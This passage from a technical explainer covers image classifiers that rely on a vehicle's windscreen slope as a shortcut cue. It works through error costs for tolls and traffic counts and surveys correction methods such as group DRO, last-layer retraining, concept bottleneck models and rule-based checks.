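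They copied each patch to 198 positions in the picture it came from and showed the results to the first network. Its rate of false "car" answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. On average, a patch caused a false answer at 20.6 of the 198 positions, compared with 11.9 for randomly chosen patches. Scrambling a patch's pixels or replacing them with their average colour reduced this number to below 8. The content of the patches therefore mattered, but pasting almost anything into a picture had some effect.

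Cars have windows, but the windows this network used to recognise cars were in walls. A network that responded to sloping glass in the same way might treat a greenhouse behind a van as evidence for "automobile". This would be as clear a fault as relying on the street, even though sloping glass resembles part of a car.

### Mistakes among small vans

If a classifier weighs cues, most of its mistakes should involve vehicles with cues from more than one class. Huttunen and colleagues found something like this at the port gates. Their network sorted vehicles into buses, trucks, vans and small cars, and they report that it had problems with vehicles "between two classes", such as small vans and ambulances. All three mistakes they show involve small vans.

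The researchers tested the network on a tenth of their 6,555 pictures, so an accuracy of 97.75 per cent means only about 15 errors. They looked through these but did not publish a count by type of vehicle. They also did not show which features caused the errors, although the network's early layers seemed to respond to grilles and headlights.

Some apparent errors may not be the network's mistakes. Huttunen and colleagues say that wrong answers often involved ambiguous labels, and that people would also find the vehicles hard to classify. Without a written definition, there is no way to tell whether the network or the person who labelled the picture was wrong. An approval certificate would settle whether a vehicle is M1 or N1, but not whether it belongs to a class that just means "looks like a van".

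### Judging a particular classifier

Whether reliance on the windscreen is a fault in a given system depends mainly on four things:

- whether the link between slope and class is stable where the system will run
- how common conflict cases are there
- what a mistake costs, and who pays for it
- whether the label is meant to record appearance or legal status

A traffic counter and a toll system could use the same camera and network, but they differ on most of these points. A road planner who uses a counter needs only correct totals. In the invented fleet of 500 automobiles and 500 goods vehicles, a program that uses only the slope misclassifies about 79 of each, so the mistakes cancel out and the totals are right.

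They do not cancel if the classes are unequal. With 800 automobiles and 200 goods vehicles, the same program would report 705 and 295, which overstates the goods traffic by almost half. The planner can correct this if the error rates are known. If a is the true share of automobiles, then

reported share = 0.84a + 0.16(1 − a)

Solving this for a reported share of 0.705 gives 0.80, the true figure. The correction works only while the slopes within each class stay the same. On a road used by 500 automobiles and 500 of the courier firm's vans, the program would report 807 automobiles, and the correction would raise that error further, to a count of about 950. The planner therefore needs to check a sample of vehicles on each road. If the count is only used to estimate how much space the traffic takes up, though, the mistake hardly matters, because a van based on a hatchback is close in size to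 a car.

If the toll were £3 for vehicles in M1 and £8 for those in N1, about 159 of every 1,000 drivers in the fleet with equal numbers of each would pay the wrong amount. Undercharging some drivers does not compensate those who were overcharged.

The two kinds of mistake may also have different costs. Suppose overcharging a car costs the operator £20 in refunds and complaints, while undercharging a van loses £5. The operator should then charge the higher rate only when the odds that a vehicle is a goods vehicle are better than four to one, which moves the cut from 40 to about 45.5 degrees. This lowers the cost of mistakes from nearly £2,000 to about £1,400 per 1,000 vehicles, but 38 per cent of the goods vehicles now pay the car rate.

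The new cutoff doesn't help the owner of the people carrier with a windscreen at 46 degrees. The windscreen's slope never changes, so the system would make the same mistake on every trip. Someone who used the road 250 times a year would overpay by £1,250 unless they complained. An average error rate doesn't show this, because it doesn't distinguish repeated mistakes about one person from mistakes spread across many people.

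Accuracy on conflict cases is also hard to measure when they are rare. If they make up 2 per cent of the traffic, a test set of 1,000 pictures contains about 20. A classifier that gets 12 of them right has an estimated accuracy of 60 per cent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80. A toll operator would need to collect many more of these pictures on purpose.

A toll also gives people a reason to change the cues. Ford fitted disposable seats to save import duty, and a van owner could stick imitation rear windows on the side panels for much less. The windscreen's slope is expensive to alter, so in this respect it is a better cue than rear windows. But the toll depends on legal status, and 10 kg of soundproofing can put two identical-looking vans in different classes. Relying on the slope to set the toll is therefore a fault, even if the classifier is usually right.

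## Making a classifier follow a stated definition

A toll operator whose classifier relies on the windscreen has a fault to correct, and can do so by changing the training pictures, the training procedure or the structure of the classifier. Some newer models also accept a definition in words. A road planner with the same classifier may not need to correct it, and should probably keep it unchanged, because most corrections make the classifier less accurate on ordinary traffic.

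### Balancing the training pictures

Suppose the operator has 1,000 training pictures (the numbers are invented) and sorts them by class and slope.

| Group | Pictures | Correct answers from slope alone | Weight that balances the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, sloping windscreen | 475 | 475 | 1 |
| Automobile, upright windscreen | 25 | 0 | 19 |
| Goods vehicle, sloping windscreen | 25 | 0 | 19 |
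| Goods vehicle, upright windscreen | 475 | 475 | 1 |

A classifier that uses only the slope gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right, an overall accuracy of 95 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

The most direct remedy is to collect 450 more conflict cases of each kind. If that is too expensive, the operator can remove ordinary pictures until every group has 25, which discards 90 per cent of the data, or count each conflict case 19 times in the average loss. After any of these changes, a sloping windscreen is as likely to belong to a goods vehicle as to an automobile, so the slope shifts the log-odds by zero instead of 2.94. A network that used only the slope could previously reach an average loss of 0.20, but now it can't do better than 0.69, the loss from guessing. To lower the loss further, it has to use another feature.

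That feature may be another cue, such as rear windows. Balancing both cues takes eight groups. If 5 per cent of automobiles lack rear windows, only about one of the 25 upright automobiles will lack them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this among three basic limits of methods that depend on groups. The other two are that someone first has to find out which group each picture belongs to, and that a few pictures can't represent all the variety within a rare group.

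Slope is also continuous, so two bands may be too coarse. In the earlier fleet with average slopes of 32 and 48 degrees, the automobiles above 40 degrees average about 44 degrees and the goods vehicles above 40 degrees average about 50. A network could still use slope to separate these two upright groups, even if they were the same size. Narrower bands would reduce this problem, but some would contain very few pictures.

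### Training for the worst group

Weights based only on the size of each group take no account of how hard the group is to learn. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead train the network to minimise

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the training procedure gives each group a weight q, and the weights add up to one. At each step, it multiplies a group's q by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one again. It then adjusts the network as usual, with each group's loss multiplied by its q.

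Suppose each conflict group in the table has an average loss of 3 and each ordinary group has 0.05, η is 0.1, and all four weights start at 0.25. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, each conflict group's weight would rise to 0.475 and each ordinary group's would fall to 0.025. In practice, the conflict groups' losses fall as the network learns them, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

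Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark they built by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.7 per cent, weighting the groups by size gave 88.0 per cent, and group DRO gave 91.4 per cent.

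Group DRO's advantage over fixed weights was larger in a language task, where a network had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and could use words such as "never" as a cue. Fixed weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8 per cent, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7 per cent.

These results depended on strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly. With standard settings, the networks classified every Waterbirds training picture correctly, probably by memorising the rare ones, and group DRO reached only 76.9 per cent accuracy on the worst group in the test set. When every loss is close to zero, no group stands out as the worst. Fixed weights have the same weakness, because a loss that close to zero remains small even when multiplied by 19.

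Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a heavy penalty on large weights, which raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6 per cent. They then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant, because small groups are easier to memorise. With C at 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.03 for the largest group, of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5 per cent.

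Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture and a lot of tuning. It also reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent, because the background helps to classify most of the pictures.

### Retraining the last layer

A cheaper method leaves most of the network alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

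1. Train a network on all the pictures in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, and freeze the rest.
3. Choose a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group, preferably pictures that the network has not seen.
4. Run them through the frozen layers and train a new last layer on the resulting features.

Suppose a network has one feature that is +1 for a sloping windscreen and −1 for an upright one, and another that is +1 if there is no load bed and −1 if there is one. If the old last layer gives them weights of 3 and 1, a pickup with sloping glass gets a score of 3 − 1, or 2, which means "automobile". If retraining only the last layer changes the weights to 0.2 and 2.5, the features stay the same, but the score becomes 0.2 − 2.5, or −2.3, which means "goods vehicle".

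On Waterbirds this did about as well as group DRO, although it needed group labels only for a validation set.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Weighting by group size | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary training, Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% |

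The two results for ordinary training differ by 11 points, so a gap of one or two points between the best methods is little evidence that one is better than another.

Retraining the last layer could work only if the earlier layers already represented the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by showing an ordinarily trained network the same birds on a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained on pictures in which every bird appeared on its usual background went from 38.4 to 94 per cent. So the networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the bird too little weight when the background was typical of the other class.

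These networks had already learned from a large collection of general photographs, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. However, networks trained from scratch on versions of Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle pictures gave much the same result. When the digit matched the class in 95 or 99 per cent of the training pictures, a new last layer could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone, but it could not when the digit matched every time. The training pictures for a vehicle classifier should therefore include at least some upright cars and sloping vans, or the network may never learn the better feature.

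Retraining only the last layer also has limits when earlier layers rely on the cue. Standard networks tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. In pictures where texture and shape matched different classes, an ordinary network chose the shape's class 21.4 per cent of the time. Training a new last layer on pictures with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0 per cent, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent.

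### Where the comparisons of 2025 and 2026 leave these methods

Last-layer retraining and group DRO are still standard baselines. *SAGE* (2026) lists their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds as 92.9 per cent and 89.9 per cent, respectively. Other recent work has examined why these methods succeed and when they fail.

Earlier studies had reported that last-layer retraining helped even when the new pictures were as unbalanced as the old ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that it gave no improvement over ordinary training when the new pictures had the same balance of groups as the old ones, and a large improvement when the balance was better. Their experiments did not support their initial explanation for the earlier results, which was that pictures the network had not seen gave the new layer less distorted features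 to work with. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the conflict cases, and an operator who retrains the last layer on another random sample of traffic should expect little improvement.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested what happens when conflict cases are very scarce. In most of its experiments, each rare group had only eight training pictures. It also tested a method that generates new conflict cases. An image generator changes a training picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a person judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. For vehicles, this might produce a picture of a van with a more inclined windscreen, labelled "goods vehicle". The table gives worst-group accuracies for four of the nine experiments.

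| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Generated conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling faces; a watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Cancer in tissue; the hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

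The follicles are the closest match to the windscreen. The number of cell layers defines a follicle's stage, and growing follicles also tend to be larger, so the cue is a property of the object itself. In this experiment the smallest group had 93 training pictures instead of eight, and last-layer retraining did as well as anything else. (The test set had only about 150 pictures, so the four-point difference means little.)

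Generated conflict cases gave the best average across groups in six of the nine experiments. Like ordinary last-layer retraining, this method retrained only the last layer, so its advantage presumably came from the extra pictures. But in a second version of the cancer task it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to ordinary last-layer retraining, which had to reuse pictures the network had already seen. An unbiased network replaced the human judge, and one of the study's two authors helped develop the winning method, so an independent test would be welcome.

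The study also tried using a concept vector to make a network less sensitive to a cue. One version adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × S(x)²

Here S(x) is the sensitivity to the concept vector, as described earlier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the smiling faces, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0 to 65.4 per cent. For vehicles, its success would depend on a vector that represents slope and little else. If the vector partly represented rear windows or load beds, the penalty would apply to the network's use of those too.

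*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that a network can score well on the worst group and still represent the cue. Last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a developer who later reuses them for another task could easily bring back the reliance on slope.

### Predicting named properties first

The methods so far reduce reliance on the slope without telling the network what to use instead. In 2020 Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which do specify this. The first part of such a model predicts a list of named properties from the picture, and the second part predicts the class from that list alone:

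properties = g(picture)

class = f(properties)

For vehicles, the properties could include an open load bed, a second row of seats and a barrier behind the driver. Koh and colleagues tested their models on bird species and knee X-rays, and found them about as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can also correct a property by hand, such as a load bed the model missed, and get a new answer. The main drawback is that someone has to label every property in the training pictures.

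The second part can be another trained network, but that network may again learn tendencies, such as giving most weight to whichever property best predicts the class in the training fleet. The operator can instead write the second part as a rule. Under the American regulations, one line of that rule would assign every vehicle that carries property on an open bed to the non-passenger class, regardless of how its windscreen looks.

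A strict rule excludes a vehicle if the first part of the model misses even one defining condition. Suppose a class has three such conditions, and the model detects each of them in 95 per cent of the vehicles that meet it. If the mistakes are independent, only about 86 per cent of the vehicles in the class pass all three tests.

The detectors are also trained networks, so they may rely on cues themselves. If most vehicles with a second row of seats have sloping windscreens, a seat detector may respond to the windscreen, much as the bird network predicted the properties of bills that researchers had erased. This problem should be easier to deal with in a detector than in the whole classifier, because an operator can balance the pictures for one property at a time and repeat the test with rendered windscreens on each detector. A load-bed detector whose output changes with the slope of the windscreen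 clearly has a fault, whatever the system is for.

The detectors' outputs can also carry information beyond the listed properties. If the detectors give graded outputs and both parts train together, the load-bed output might settle at 0.02 for vans with upright glass and 0.06 for cars with sloping glass. Neither has a load bed, but the second part could use the difference to tell them apart. Rounding each output to yes or no before applying the rule prevents this.

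### Adding rules to an existing network

Researchers can also impose a rule on a network that has already been trained. Wagner and Garcez, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, did this with a network that recognised zebras. They first trained small detectors on its internal activations for properties such as stripes and membership of the horse family, using 150 pictures per property. The network classified nearly every striped, horse-like animal as a zebra, including the quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat. Wagner and Garcez then added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal that is not black and white is not a zebra, and retrained the network to satisfy it.

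Training needs a quantity that changes gradually, so the method gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One common formula for the truth of "if A then B" is 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the truths of A and B. For example, one rule is "if there is an open load bed, the vehicle is not an automobile". If "there is an open load bed" has a truth of 0.9 and "the vehicle is not an automobile" has a truth of 0.2, the rule has a truth of 0.28. Retraining can raise the rule's truth to 0.91 by increasing the truth of "the vehicle is not an automobile" to 0.9.

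The network could also satisfy the rule by no longer detecting the load bed. Lowering the bed's truth to 0.1 raises the rule's truth to 0.92 while the network still classifies the vehicle as an automobile. This apparently did not happen in the zebra experiment. Five rounds of retraining raised the rule's truth from 0.09 to 0.94 and lowered the quagga's zebra score to 0.08, while the network still recognised the quagga as striped and horse-like with a truth of 0.97. But Wagner and Garcez do not report the retrained network's accuracy on other pictures, so the side effects are unknown.

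A more cautious option is to leave the network unchanged and use the rules to check its answers. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) developed such checks for networks that detect objects for self-driving cars. One rule is that eyes usually belong to an obstacle, so a network that detects eyes internally but reports no obstacle has probably made a mistake. The checks uncovered a substantial share of errors while the networks were running. A toll system could similarly send a vehicle to a person for review if its network detected a load bed but answered "automobile". This doesn't correct the classifier, and it can't catch mistakes that the detectors also make.

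People can also write graded rules without training a network. *Vehicles recognition using fuzzy descriptors of image segments* (Płaczek, 2009) describes a program that divides a traffic image into segments, such as the visible faces of a vehicle, and compares their areas, proportions and positions with those of a three-dimensional model for each of five classes: car, van, truck, bus and tractor-trailer. A person chooses the models, and each comparison gives a degree of match. For instance, a segment's ratio of width to height might match fully between 1.6 and 2.0, and the match might fall steadily to zero at 1.2 and 2.4. A ratio of 1.4 would then score 0.5. If the segment's area matched fully, its shape score would be the average of the two, 0.75.

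The system classified nearly 90 per cent of its test pictures correctly, although the results depended heavily on finding the right segments. Anyone can look up why it preferred one class to another, which is an advantage over a trained network. But because it averages the matches, a good match can make up for a bad one, and the system picks the class with the highest score even if that score is only 0.31. It therefore weighs cues as a network does, except that a person chooses the cues in advance. These cues all concern the vehicle's visible shape, so none of them is a defining condition of M1 or N1.

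### Giving a model the definition in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and produces text, so an operator can paste in the legal definition and ask whether the vehicle meets it. This requires no additional training pictures, and the operator can change the definition in a minute. But the model learned from a huge number of pictures and texts in which cars mostly look like typical cars, so it may give the typical answer without checking the definition's conditions.

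In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues tested vision language models on altered versions of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs and an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. When asked to count the legs or stripes, the models tended to give the usual number. Their average accuracy on the counting tasks was about 17 per cent. Telling them to rely only on the picture, or to check their answers, raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. A model that relies on memory to count a dog's legs might well do the same when counting the seats of a familiar van after its owner has removed a row.

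Newer models may do much better, so an operator should test the one they intend to use. One way is to keep the picture fixed and change the definition. If the limit on passenger seats drops from eight to three, a five-seat saloon should no longer count as an automobile. A model that still calls it one is not following the new definition. The operator should also repeat the test with conflict cases, and ask the model to report each condition separately so that a person can see which one it got wrong.

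Written descriptions can also help to suppress a cue in classifiers that match pictures with text. *$A^2$* (2026) summarises Roboshot, a method in which a language model reads a description of the task and describes helpful and misleading features. The method then strengthens the helpful features in the classifier's representation of the picture and weakens the misleading ones. This might reduce the influence of the windscreen, but the classifier would still not check whether the vehicle meets the definition.

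### Adding what the picture leaves out

None of these methods can recover a defining condition that is missing from the input, and a photograph does not show a van's permitted mass. A system that has to apply the legal definition needs another input, such as a registration record, an approval certificate or a seat count made inside the vehicle.

The obvious solution for a toll is to read the number plate and look up the vehicle's category. Suppose the cameras can read 97 per cent of plates, the records are correct, and the operator uses the slope-only classifier for the rest. About 5 drivers in 1,000 would pay the wrong toll in the fleet with equal numbers of automobiles and goods vehicles, compared with 159 if the classifier judged every vehicle. Dirty plates, foreign vehicles and out-of-date records would raise the real figure, and the operator would have to handle personal data. But drivers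 charged wrongly could show their registration documents, and the operator could correct the record once instead of refunding them after every trip.
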